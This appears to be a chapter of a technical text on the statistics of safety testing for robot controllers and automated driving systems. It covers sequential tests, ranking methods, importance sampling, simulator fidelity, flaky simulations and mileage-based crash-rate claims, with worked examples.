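STEP, a method proposed by Snyder and colleagues, does the hard calculation before the first trial. The tester chooses an error limit and a maximum number of trials per controller. A computer then works out, for each number of trials, which pairs of success counts differ enough to stop the test. It divides the error limit evenly among the trials, so with a 5% limit and a maximum of 50 trials, each trial adds 0.1% to the error allowed so far. To stay within the allowed error, it checks about 100 success rates that two equally good controllers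 might share.

They applied the rule to completed series of trials to see when it would have stopped:

| Comparison | Observed success rates | Trials made per controller or condition | STEP would have stopped at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and later version of one controller | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two controllers | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |
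| Stacking cubes in simulation, two controllers | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The towel and spill tests stopped at these points with a maximum of 50 trials. Raising the maximum to 500 moved the stopping points only to 23 and 13 trials, respectively, so a tester loses little by allowing a long series.

The carrot result is more typical of research on small improvements. If 68% and 76% were the true success rates, even a near-optimal test designed with those rates known in advance would need about 500 trials of each controller for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 trials of each, the chance is about one half.

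The paper's reported reduction of up to 32% in trials is relative to earlier sequential methods, not to fixed plans. The figure comes from three simulated tasks, for which STEP needed 392 trials per controller in total, while the two older methods needed 554 and 578. Most of the reduction came from stacking cubes, where both controllers nearly always failed. On another task, one of the older methods stopped slightly sooner.

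The towel trials also used only five starting positions, ten times each. Outcomes from the same position are probably correlated, so the effective number of trials may be well below 50.

### Scoring partial progress

When two controllers both fail a long task, a success-or-failure test doesn't show which is better, even if one nearly finished. *Beyond Binary Success* proposes N-SCORE, a sequential test that scores each trial from 0 to 1, for example by the share of subtasks completed.

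The evidence for the new controller starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (new controller's score − old controller's score)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend only on earlier trials. The tester stops when the evidence reaches 1 divided by the error limit, which is 20 for a 5% limit. If ξ is 0.5 and the new controller completes 80% of the task each time while the old one completes 40%, every pair multiplies the evidence by 1.2, and it passes 20 after 17 pairs.

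If the new controller is no better, each factor averages at most 1, however the tester chooses ξ. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the evidence has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the tester looks. Wald's test has the same structure but uses fixed factors, multiplying the evidence by 1.1 after a success and by 0.1 after a failure.

Snyder and colleagues tried the method on recorded trials of ten household tasks, five simulated and five real. They compared a controller trained first on many tasks with one trained on a single task. When a method could not reach a decision on a task, they counted all of that task's recorded trials.

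| Method | Simulated trials | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, partial progress | 598 | 286 |

N-SCORE needed more trials than STEP when each trial was scored only as a success or failure, so its large saving comes from using partial scores. The saving in trials over the fixed plan reaches 70% in simulation and 43% on real robots. On the real robots, an older method using the same partial scores needed slightly fewer trials than N-SCORE, at 260.

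Progress scores also measure something different from task completion. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* reports a pancake-making controller that picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 trials but completed the whole task in only four. Its progress score would be respectable and useful for development, but a safety claim about finishing the task has to count the other 19 trials as failures.

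### Ranking several controllers

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of controllers. Seven controllers make 21 pairs, and 15 make 105. The usual protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error limit equally among the pairs, so each comparison needs much stronger evidence.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead reuses the error allowance from pairs that have already been decided. Suppose three controllers make three pairs and the total limit is 30%. In the simplest version, each pair starts with 10%. Once one pair is decided, its share is split between the other two, which then have 15% each. Once the second is decided, the last pair gets the full 30%. The method also chooses which controller to run next, concentrating on undecided pairs. The chance of any wrong ordering stays within the total limit.

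On real-robot data for four controllers, AnyRank needed about half as many trials as the Bonferroni correction, but the saving varies. With simulated data for ten controllers and up to 5,000 trials each, AnyRank needed 3,259 trials and Bonferroni needed 5,191. With five controllers and up to 500 trials each, AnyRank needed 1,102 and Bonferroni needed 1,170.

A tester can give the method a guess at the ranking, perhaps from a simulator, as long as the guess is fixed before the real trials begin. A bad guess may waste trials but doesn't invalidate the result. In a towel-folding test, a good guess reduced the total only from 204 trials to 195.

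Many public leaderboards use Bradley–Terry models, which turn pairwise preferences into a complete ranking even when there is little data. Badithela and colleagues found that such rankings changed order as trials accumulated. After 1,200 trials, the leaderboard's method ranked one controller above another, but AnyRank reversed that order when it used all the data. AnyRank often leaves controllers tied, which more fairly reflects what the trials can distinguish.

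### Better is not the same as safe enough

All three comparison methods can reach a decision while both controllers are far from safe. STEP could distinguish the two towel-folding controllers after 19 trials each. Even if the better one had succeeded in all 19 trials, and the tester had fixed that number beforehand, the results would support a success probability of only 85%. Over the full 50 trials it failed four times, which supports a success probability of about 83%.

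Conversely, two controllers that both succeed 99.9% of the time could each meet a demanding claim, even though a comparison might run for thousands of trials without separating them. Similarly, the "no decision" result in the carrot task doesn't show whether either controller is good enough.

A laboratory can use the same trials to compare controllers and to support a safety claim, but the safety claim needs its own stopping rule. If the laboratory stops when one controller pulls ahead, it tends to stop while that controller is on a lucky streak. The exact limits for a fixed number of runs would then overstate the winner's reliability.

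### Whether another tester would get the same result

Two testers can follow the same sound plan with the same arm and still disagree. An arm that succeeds in 99% of trials passes the 29-trial zero-failure test 75% of the time, so two independent testers agree only 62% of the time. With Wald's test they agree about 96% of the time, because this arm nearly always passes it. Under either test, if an arm has a 50% chance of passing, two testers agree only half the time.

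The people who score trials also add variation. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* reports that three of its authors watched an arm pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and one a success, because nobody had written down whether the cup had to stay upright.

*RoboChallenge* compared three kinds of tester on two tasks. The controllers' developers got the best results, partly because they moved the objects towards positions where earlier attempts had succeeded. Results varied most for newcomers who had read only the instructions. The service now overlays a reference photograph on the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. The service's developers found that this gave steadier results than relying on experienced testers.

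Average success rates can be quite stable under a controlled protocol. *RoboDojo* (2026) repeated its real-robot evaluation three times for each of three controllers, and the standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. The overall rate is an average over 18 tasks, so the success rate on any one task may have varied more.

In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, under which two testers should report exactly the same number. They divide the scale into intervals that all testers share. Each tester samples until the estimate is precise enough, then reports the midpoint of the interval that contains it.

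A trial of this method on a humanoid robot measured how far its hand ended up from a reference point after repeated movements. The intervals were about 0.19 mm wide, and the trial was designed so that two testers would agree at least 90% of the time. Of 200 repeat tests, 196 matched the original result. Each repeat test used about 600 movements, while ISO 9283, the international standard for industrial arms, recommends 20 to 50.

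Rounding probably explains much of this agreement. The comparison procedure, adapted from ISO 9283, reported unrounded averages of 700 movements, which would almost never match exactly even if they were very close. Rounding fails when the true value lies on the border between two intervals, because half the testers will then round up and half down, however many movements they make. All 200 repeats tested one humanoid in one study, so they are weak evidence about what a different laboratory would find.

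Estimating failure rates this way takes many trials. Weng and colleagues' stopping formula requires about 1,600 trials to estimate a 5% failure rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence.

### When the laboratory changes during the series

All these sequential methods assume independent trials under unchanging conditions, but conditions can change over a long series. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which tested controllers on a set of low-cost arms, reports several such problems. The light varied, and a carton and some velcro wore out. In one test cell, the front camera was misaligned for every controller except one. This could make that one controller look better than it was, and statistics applied afterwards cannot separate the camera's effect from the controller's.

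*CLIFT* (2026) warns that differences in placement, lighting and wear can obscure the real difference between controllers. It reuses the same starting layouts for every comparison, which removes one source of unfairness. However, the results then describe only those layouts, and the lighting can still change between one controller's trials and the next.

Interleaving the trials of two controllers keeps changes over time from favoring one of them. Suppose two equally good controllers each succeed in 90% of trials in the morning and 70% in the afternoon, when the sun reaches the table. If the tester runs 50 trials of one in the morning and 50 of the other in the afternoon, the expected scores are 45 and 35, a gap that would usually be significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level. If each controller gets 25 trials in each half of the day, the expected score is 40 for both.

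Strict alternation leaves a smaller risk, since one controller may always start from the scene that the other has just disturbed. Randomizing the order within each pair avoids this. *RoboChallenge* describes a blind version in which the random choice comes only after the tester has set up the scene.

Badithela and colleagues also checked their data for drift and found no significant sign of it in any of 34 controllers, at a 10% level. This is only mildly reassuring, because the check is probably cautious and could miss moderate changes. If it had a 10% false-alarm rate for each controller, it would flag about three of the 34 on average even without drift, and would flag none only 3% of the time.

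Interleaving cannot protect a safety claim about a single controller from changing conditions, and stopping early makes the problem worse. An arm that fails 1% of trials in the morning and 20% in the afternoon, and is used equally in both, fails 10.5% of the time overall, so Wald's test should pass it less than 5% of the time. But if the tester starts in the morning and has time for 60 trials before the light changes, the arm passes within those trials about 91% of the time.

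To prevent this, the tester can choose the time of day and starting position at random for each trial, which makes the trials representative but takes more setup. An easier safeguard is to require a minimum number of sessions, spread over the conditions in the claim, before a pass counts. Even if the score reaches 2.94 on the first morning, the tester carries on, and later failures still lower it.

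## Simulated driving, where runs are cheap but the simulator may be wrong

In a driving simulator, the light changes only when the tester changes it, and a run takes seconds of computing time. The tester can draw the conditions for each run at random from all those the claim covers and make thousands of runs overnight. This removes most of the practical reasons for small samples and shared sessions. But a good driving system fails so rarely that testing it still takes a lot of computing time, and its failure probability may be different in the simulator than on the road.

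### Checking a goal on simulated traces

Engineers call the basic method statistical model checking. The tester writes the goal as an exact condition on a trace, the record of one simulated run. The simulator produces a trace, a second program checks whether it meets the condition, and a statistical routine updates the count and decides whether to make another run. Ordinary model checking explores the states a system can reach, but a complex system has far too many. The statistical version only has to run the system, but its answer has a chance of being wrong.

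In *Statistical Model Checking for Safety Critical Hybrid Systems*, Kim, Kim and Kim tried the method on a simulated fuel controller for a car. The controller reads four sensors and shuts down the engine if several fail at once. Three of the sensors failed at random, for one second at a time. The goal was to keep the fuel rate from ever staying at zero for a full second during a 100-second run.

One question was whether the controller met this goal in at least half of all runs. With a 1% limit on each kind of error, a fixed plan of up to 1,501 runs reached an answer after 858 on average, while Wald's sequential test needed 49. The fixed plan rejected the stricter claim that the controller succeeds in at least 90% of runs.

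### How many runs an estimate takes

A tester may want to know the failure probability itself, instead of only whether it is below some limit. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the observed share of failures, p̂, differs from the true probability p by ε or more after n independent runs:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the error the tester will accept, and solving for n gives

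n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The tester needs 18,445 runs for an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence. Here δ is 0.05, so ln(2/δ) is 3.689, and dividing that by 2 × 0.01² gives 18,444.4. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Kim and colleagues left a method based on this kind of bound out of their comparison because it took too long. Each run in their fixed-plan tests took about 2.7 seconds, so 18,445 runs would take nearly 14 hours.

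The formula gives the same number of runs for every system because it must hold for any failure probability. If that probability is around 5%, about 1,800 runs usually give the same precision.

For rare failures, an error of 0.01 is useless. A car that fails once in 10,000 runs and one that fails once in 200 could both produce an estimate of "between 0 and 1%". The tester needs a small error relative to p. The standard error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), and setting 1.96 standard errors equal to a tenth of p gives

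n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.1² × p)

For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, this is about 3.8 million runs, or four months at 2.7 seconds each. About 384 of them would end in failure. This relative precision requires nearly the same number of failures however rare they are, so halving the failure probability roughly doubles the number of runs needed.

Setting an upper limit on a failure probability takes far fewer runs than estimating it. By the zero-failure rule, 29,956 runs without a failure are enough to claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000.

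### Sampling the hard cases more often

Most simulated driving is uneventful and provides little information about crashes. With importance sampling, the tester simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this:

weight = (natural probability of the situation) / (its probability in the test)

The estimate is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

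Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is hard, because another car cuts in very close. The tested car crashes in 10% of hard encounters and never in easy ones, so its overall crash probability is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The tester makes half of the simulated encounters hard. Each crash in a hard encounter then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 encounters are hard and about 500 end in a crash, which gives

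500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0001

This is the right answer, and reaching it to within 10% takes about 7,300 runs instead of 3.8 million.

Real traffic doesn't divide neatly into hard and easy encounters. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply the idea to whole laps of simulated city driving. At each moment, the method scores every nearby vehicle's possible manoeuvres by multiplying the probability that a human driver would make the manoeuvre by the probability that it would lead to a crash. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and the method makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. All other vehicles drive naturally. The weight of a lap is the product of the ratios of natural to modified probability at every step.

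*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a real driving system and reports a speed-up of orders of magnitude. The speed-up depends heavily on how often the car crashes. Plain simulation would need about 128,000 miles to collect 384 crashes from the tested system, which crashed once every 332 miles, but 128 million miles for a car that crashes as rarely as a human driver.

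### When the test misses a way of failing

Importance sampling works only if the tester knows roughly where the failures are. Suppose the car in the example also crashes in one in 10,000 easy encounters, perhaps because a certain shadow causes a software error. Its true crash probability is now about 2 in 10,000. About 3,650 of the 7,300 runs are easy encounters, and there is a 69% chance that none of them triggers the fault. When that happens, the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, half the true value, but the calculated error is still only 10%.

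If one easy run ends in a crash, that crash has a weight of nearly 2, a thousand times that of a crash in a hard encounter. It raises the estimate to about 3.7 in 10,000, almost twice the true value. The method is unbiased because such errors cancel over many repetitions of the assessment, but a tester usually makes the assessment once. If the tester leaves out easy encounters, the estimate stays at half the true value no matter how many runs the tester adds.

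Liu and colleagues include natural driving in their tests, which avoids that last problem. But they estimate the chance of a crash using a model of human driving in place of the tested car, so a manoeuvre that a human would handle easily gets little extra weight, even if the tested car's software handles it badly.

Concentrating on hard cases isn't always the best way to find faults either. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare spreading tests evenly over classes of scenario with drawing them as they occur on the road. Suppose a fault causes 1% of runs to fail in just one of 20 classes, and the tester has 200 runs:

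| Share of driving in the faulty class | Chance of finding the fault with 10 runs per class | Chance with runs drawn as on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 63% |

The even plan is better when the faulty class is rare, but a fault in a rare class also matters less. Zhao and colleagues cite an old IBM study in which more than 60% of software faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Fixing many such faults may barely change the failure probability.

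### Grading test cases by difficulty

Besides the simulated laps, the 2026 assessment has a more conventional part that tests 14 driving skills one at a time. One skill is responding to a car that cuts in. A cut-in test case is defined by the gap between the cars when the other one starts to move across and by their difference in speed. Liu and colleagues grade each case by the gentlest braking that would still avoid a collision, and they set the boundaries between grades by comparison with human drivers. For cut-ins, they took 11,701 recorded examples from a public driving dataset.

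The table gives their boundaries for cut-ins. The last column converts them to gaps for a car closing at 5 m/s, assuming it brakes at once.

| Difficulty | Braking needed | Gap at a closing speed of 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 0.27 m/s² | over 46 m |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² | 6.4 to 46 m |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² | 2.8 to 6.4 m |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² | 1.8 to 2.8 m |
| Impossible | over 7.06 m/s² | under 1.8 m |

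When human drivers brake in cut-ins, they brake as hard as the high level requires less than 1% of the time. The test leaves out trivial and impossible cases. Other skills have their own scales. For example, when an oncoming car drifts into the lane, the grade depends on how much time the tested car has to change lanes.

The upper boundary of 7.06 m/s² corresponds to a friction coefficient of about 0.72, a value for dry roads. At 0.60, the wet-road value from the braking example, the car could reach only 5.9 m/s², and some cases in the high band would be impossible. The grades therefore apply to one level of friction.

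### From passed cases to a number of tests

The tester cannot try every combination of gap and speed, so Liu and colleagues assume that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Each case has a neighbourhood of similar cases whose radius is one divided by the case's risk, so passing a hard case covers a narrower range of situations than passing an easy one.

Suppose the closing speed is always 5 m/s and only the gap varies. A case has a radius of 5 m at the low level, 0.6 m at the medium level and 0.15 m at the high level. Each case covers a width of twice its radius, so the low band, about 40 m wide, takes four cases. The medium band takes three, and the high band takes four although it is only about 1 m wide. Eleven cases cover every gap from 1.8 to 46 m.

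The full method turns this coverage into a confidence value. For each situation c in the covered region, it calculates the probability of a failure that the passed cases have not revealed. This probability is lower for easy situations and falls as the car passes more cases nearby. The confidence after n passed cases is

Conf(n) = 1 − ∫ (remaining failure probability at c) × q(c) dc

where q(c) is a weight proportional to the radius, so easy situations count for more. The minimum number of cases is the smallest n for which Conf(n) exceeds the target, which was 95%. This gave 36 cases for cut-ins, between 33 and 99 for each skill, and 783 in all. Liu and colleagues ran every case three times and failed the car on a skill if a single run ended in a collision.

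The 95% here is closer to a coverage target than to a limit on false acceptances, unlike the 95% in a zero-failure test. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the probability that a passed case has no hidden failure around it to 1. The remaining failure probability in the covered region is therefore zero by assumption, and the number of cases depends only on how many neighbourhoods it takes to cover the space.

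A tester could avoid the assumption by drawing cases at random. If 36 random cases all passed, the zero-failure rule would support a success probability of 92% over the situations they were drawn from. Supporting 95% would take 59 cases, all passing. The assumption therefore saves 23 cases for this skill, which seems a small benefit for the risk it adds.

### What Autoware.Universe scored

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test town, Mcity. It passed six of the 14 skills: responding to a cut-in, following another car, responding to a car that drifts over from the next lane, stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, passing a car that partly blocks the lane, and obeying a traffic light. It failed the other eight:

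| Skill | Test cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another car turning left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Another car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another car turning right in front of it | 72 | 3% |
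| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

In the lap test, the system drove about 3,500 laps, which took about 936 hours of computing. It crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about 3 times per million miles, so the system crashed about 1,000 times as often. Even if the estimate is imprecise, a gap this large leaves little doubt that the system was worse than a human driver in this simulator.

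The simulation gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images, so the crash rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect a pedestrian or a car. The simulation also covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, at up to 30 mph.

To show that their simulated traffic was realistic, Liu and colleagues report that its human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality. Their method adjusts the rates of human error until the simulated crashes resemble the real statistics, which accounts for much of the agreement. The comparison also covers only human drivers interacting with each other, and people may react differently to a self-driving car that brakes unexpectedly.

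Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 with its Full Self-Driving software on the real track, in five cases for each of two skills. The car passed all ten, which they present only as a demonstration that the method works on a track. Passing five randomly chosen cases would support a success probability of only 55%.

### Whether similar cases have similar outcomes

The neighbourhood assumption is reasonable when the outcome depends on physics. A car that stops for a pedestrian 10 m away will normally also stop for one 11 m away. Software can break this pattern, because a small change in a measured distance may make it switch to a different plan.

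The lap test found an example at a small roundabout, where another car edged in slightly and Autoware planned a new path around it, then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, and Liu and colleagues note that tests of single scenarios would have trouble finding it. The fault also counts against their own neighbourhoods, because a passed case on either side of that position would have covered that position too. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after receiving the report.

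Autoware also had a fault unrelated to difficulty as the test measures it. It stopped in the middle of a left turn, on a green light, for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights and predicted that the other car would drive on. On a scale based on how hard a car must brake, this situation would count as trivial and be left out. Leaving out trivial cases is hard to justify, because Liu and colleagues themselves cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

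A tester can check the assumption directly by drawing new cases at random from the covered region, including some far from any earlier case, after the car has passed all its planned cases. If 59 such cases all pass, they support a 95% claim for the region without relying on neighbourhoods. If one fails, the radii were too large.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

All these methods reduce sampling error, the difference between the estimate and the failure probability in the simulator. Simulator error is the difference between that probability and the one in the world. It may come from tyre friction that nobody modelled, from unrealistic traffic or, in an environment model learned from logs, from conditions that the logs never recorded. Zhao and colleagues separate the two kinds of error in one equation:

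simulated estimate − road estimate = (sampling error in simulation) + (simulator error) − (sampling error on the road)

More simulated runs reduce only the first term. Suppose a car fails in 2% of runs in the simulator but in 4% on the road, and exactly 2% of the simulated runs fail:

| Simulated runs | 95% interval for the failure probability | Does it contain the road value of 4%? |
|---|---|---|
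| 100 | 0.2% to 7.0% | yes |
| 1,000 | 1.2% to 3.1% | no |
| 10,000 | 1.7% to 2.3% | no |
| 100,000 | 1.9% to 2.1% | no |

The interval from 100 runs is wide enough to include the true failure rate, but the longer series produce narrower intervals around the wrong rate. Importance sampling has the same limitation, because it only reduces the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate in the simulator.

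### Measuring agreement with the road

To use simulated runs in a safety claim, the tester needs a limit on the simulator error. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity. A simulator meets the standard if, with probability at least 1 − α, the failure estimates from simulation and from the road differ by no more than ε:

P(|simulated estimate − road estimate| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

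In their constructed example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The standard error of the difference is 0.88 percentage points. The probability that the two estimates agree within two percentage points is 83%, below the required 95%. Doubling the simulated runs raises it only to 91%. The developers then improve the simulator, which now gives 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and the probability just meets the 95% requirement.

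After that, the tester makes 50,000 simulated runs and gets an estimate of 2.83%, with an interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. Adding the permitted error of two percentage points on either side widens the interval to between 0.7% and 5.0%, at 90% confidence. The 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower interval at the same confidence, about 2.1% to 4.7%, so adding the simulated runs has made the conclusion less precise. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their interval needs a smaller ε to be useful.

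A smaller ε requires more road tests, because the sampling error on the road also counts towards the difference. Even with a perfect simulator and unlimited simulated runs, showing agreement within 0.1 points at this near-miss rate would take about 126,000 road scenarios. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, 500 road scenarios will contain no example 95% of the time. The measure is therefore most useful for frequent events such as near misses, and a tester who relies on them has to assume that a simulator that is accurate for near misses is also accurate for crashes.

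Two equal failure rates can also come from different failures. A simulator might produce too many failures at junctions and none on wet roads, and still match the overall rate on real roads. Zhao and colleagues point out this weakness and offer their measure as an addition to more detailed comparisons. They also suggest treating the two kinds of error differently, since a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, while a hazard missing from the simulator can be catastrophic.

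### When the same input gives different outcomes

Repeating the same test in a simulator often gives different results, contrary to what many testers expect. Engineers call such tests flaky, and Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) explain the causes in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. One system they studied is a small simulated rover that follows a track, steered by a neural network that processes camera images. The time it takes to process an image depends on how busy the computer is, so the network may receive slightly different images on each run. Rounding in the physics calculations, the timing of events and delays in messages between programs add further variation. They cite an earlier study of simulated driving in which up to 74% of tests were flaky in some set-ups.

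The Autoware results show the same effect. Each case ran three times, so if repeats always agreed, the number of collisions for each skill would be a multiple of three. But 7 of the 273 runs that tested left turns across traffic ended in a collision, as did 109 of 153 for the oncoming car and 8 of 120 for merging into a roundabout. At least one case in each of these skills therefore gave both outcomes. A passed run may not predict the next run of the same case, let alone a run of a neighbouring case.

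Three repeats reveal little about a flaky case. One that fails 10% of the time will still pass all three with probability 73%.

Valle and colleagues used 30 repeats by default when shortening failed tests to help engineers find the cause. For the rover, a shorter test starts further along the track. On one circuit, shortened tests chosen with 10 repeats reproduced the original failure in 56% of runs on average, and those chosen with 30 repeats did so every time. The shortened tests often reproduced a failure more reliably than the full test. This is useful for repairs, but the failure rate of these tests does not estimate how often the rover fails in use, because they were shortened to make the rover fail.

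Flakiness does not harm an estimate of failure probability if it represents variation that also exists in the world. The tester draws a new scenario for each run, runs it once, and the random variation becomes part of the average. Flakiness that comes from the computer is another source of simulator error. A rover that leaves its track because the laptop was busy may drive better or worse with its own processor. Runs made together on an overloaded machine also share that condition, as braking runs share a road surface, so the tester should record the load and spread the runs over several machines or times.

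### Simulations that crash

Sometimes the simulator stops with an error, and the tester has to decide what to do with the unfinished run. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a simulated car crossing a junction while false information corrupts its view of the traffic. They discarded and repeated every run with a simulator error. They kept 18,356 of roughly 19,000 runs.

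Discarding runs with simulator errors doesn't bias the failure rate if the errors are unrelated to how the car drives. But errors could be more common when vehicles touch or something else unusual happens, and then discarding those runs removes failures from the count. Of about 9,000 runs without false information, Nascimento and colleagues kept 8,695, and about 1% of those ended in a collision. If all of the roughly 300 missing runs had ended in a collision, the rate would be over 4%. That is unlikely, but the remaining runs cannot rule it out.

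A zero-failure test is even more sensitive to discarded runs. Suppose 299 runs finish without a failure and the tester has discarded ten others. The usual conclusion is a failure probability of at most 1%, but if the ten were failures, the upper limit would be above 5%. A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by saving each run's random seed and starting conditions, then repeating the discarded runs after fixing the simulator. Runs that can't be repeated should count as failures in a safety claim.

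## Miles on public roads

Testing a car on public roads avoids simulator error, but the driving isn't divided into separate runs. The car drives continuously through traffic that never repeats, and the tester can record only how many crashes it has and how far it goes, a distance statisticians call exposure. The safety claim therefore states an upper limit on crashes per mile instead of a success probability per run.

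### From runs to miles

Suppose a car has r events per mile on average. Cut every mile into k short stretches and treat each stretch as a run that fails with probability r/k. In m miles there are km stretches, and if they are independent, all of them are clean with probability

(1 − r/k)^(km)

As the stretches get shorter, this approaches e^(−rm), the chance of no events under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a constant average rate. As in the zero-failure rule, the tester wants a car at the limit to pass with probability at most α, which gives

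miles = −ln α / rate

At 95% confidence, −ln α is 2.996, so the rule of three applies to miles as it does to runs.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 2.996 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it. The report also gives distances for more common events and for two harder questions, all at 95% confidence:

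| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

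The human rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. At the rates since 2014, the first distance for deaths would be between 214 and 272 million miles.

### Why two of RAND's figures are in the billions

As in the simulator, estimating a rare rate to a given relative precision takes a fixed number of events. A precision of 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96, events, so the fleet has to drive until about 96 people have died. That takes 8.8 billion miles at the human fatality rate, and more if the fleet is safer.

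Showing an improvement is hard because the expected counts are close together. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and a fleet with a 20% lower rate about 43. Chance typically shifts a count of 43 by six or seven, so the fleet would pass the test only half the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it has to drive 11 billion miles, in which it would cause about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124. If the improvement is only 5%, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

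A much safer fleet needs far fewer miles. If its death rate is 80% below the human one, it has a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and an 87% chance of passing a 578-million-mile test that allows up to two deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles to prove safety before putting the cars on sale. That still holds for a small test fleet, but a large commercial fleet can cover these distances after release.

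Deaths don't quite fit the Poisson assumption, because one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes, or the vehicles involved in them, is better, as long as the figure for human drivers uses the same unit. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with the national number of crashes per mile makes the fleet's crash rate look nearly twice as high as it is.

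### From an acceptable hazard to a required distance

Carmakers use the same formula for hazards much narrower than "any fatal crash". *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. In the example, a car's automatic braking system brakes for no reason, the opposite of the failures in the track tests, and the car behind runs into the braking car.

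The developer first chooses a benchmark, here the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, calculated from traffic statistics as the number of collisions divided by the total distance driven. The developer can divide this rate by a safety factor to set a stricter acceptable rate. The mileage formula then converts the acceptable rate into the distance the car has to drive. Suppose human drivers cause one such collision per million miles. At 95% confidence, the car has to drive 3.0 million miles without braking wrongly once, or 6.0 million with a safety factor of two.

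Suppose the car brakes wrongly after 2.9 million miles. It has failed the test, and the developer may not drive on to 4.7 million miles, the distance required by a plan that allows one event. Like the warehouse robot's extra laps, the extra miles would raise the chance of passing a car at exactly the acceptable rate, here from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues say that the developer must instead modify the system, depending on how serious the event was, and start a new test.

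Restarting the test after each modification keeps the chance of a wrong pass at α for each test, but the chance of at least one wrong pass grows with the number of tests. If the modifications make no difference, a car at the acceptable rate passes at least one of two tests 9.8% of the time and at least one of three 14% of the time. A developer who expects several attempts should therefore set a stricter α for each or show separately that the modifications worked.

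Wald's sequential test lets the developer continue after an event while still controlling the error. But it seldom shortens testing when no events occur. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, a sequential test with no events can end sooner than the ordinary test only if the developer accepts a more than 92% chance of failing a good system.

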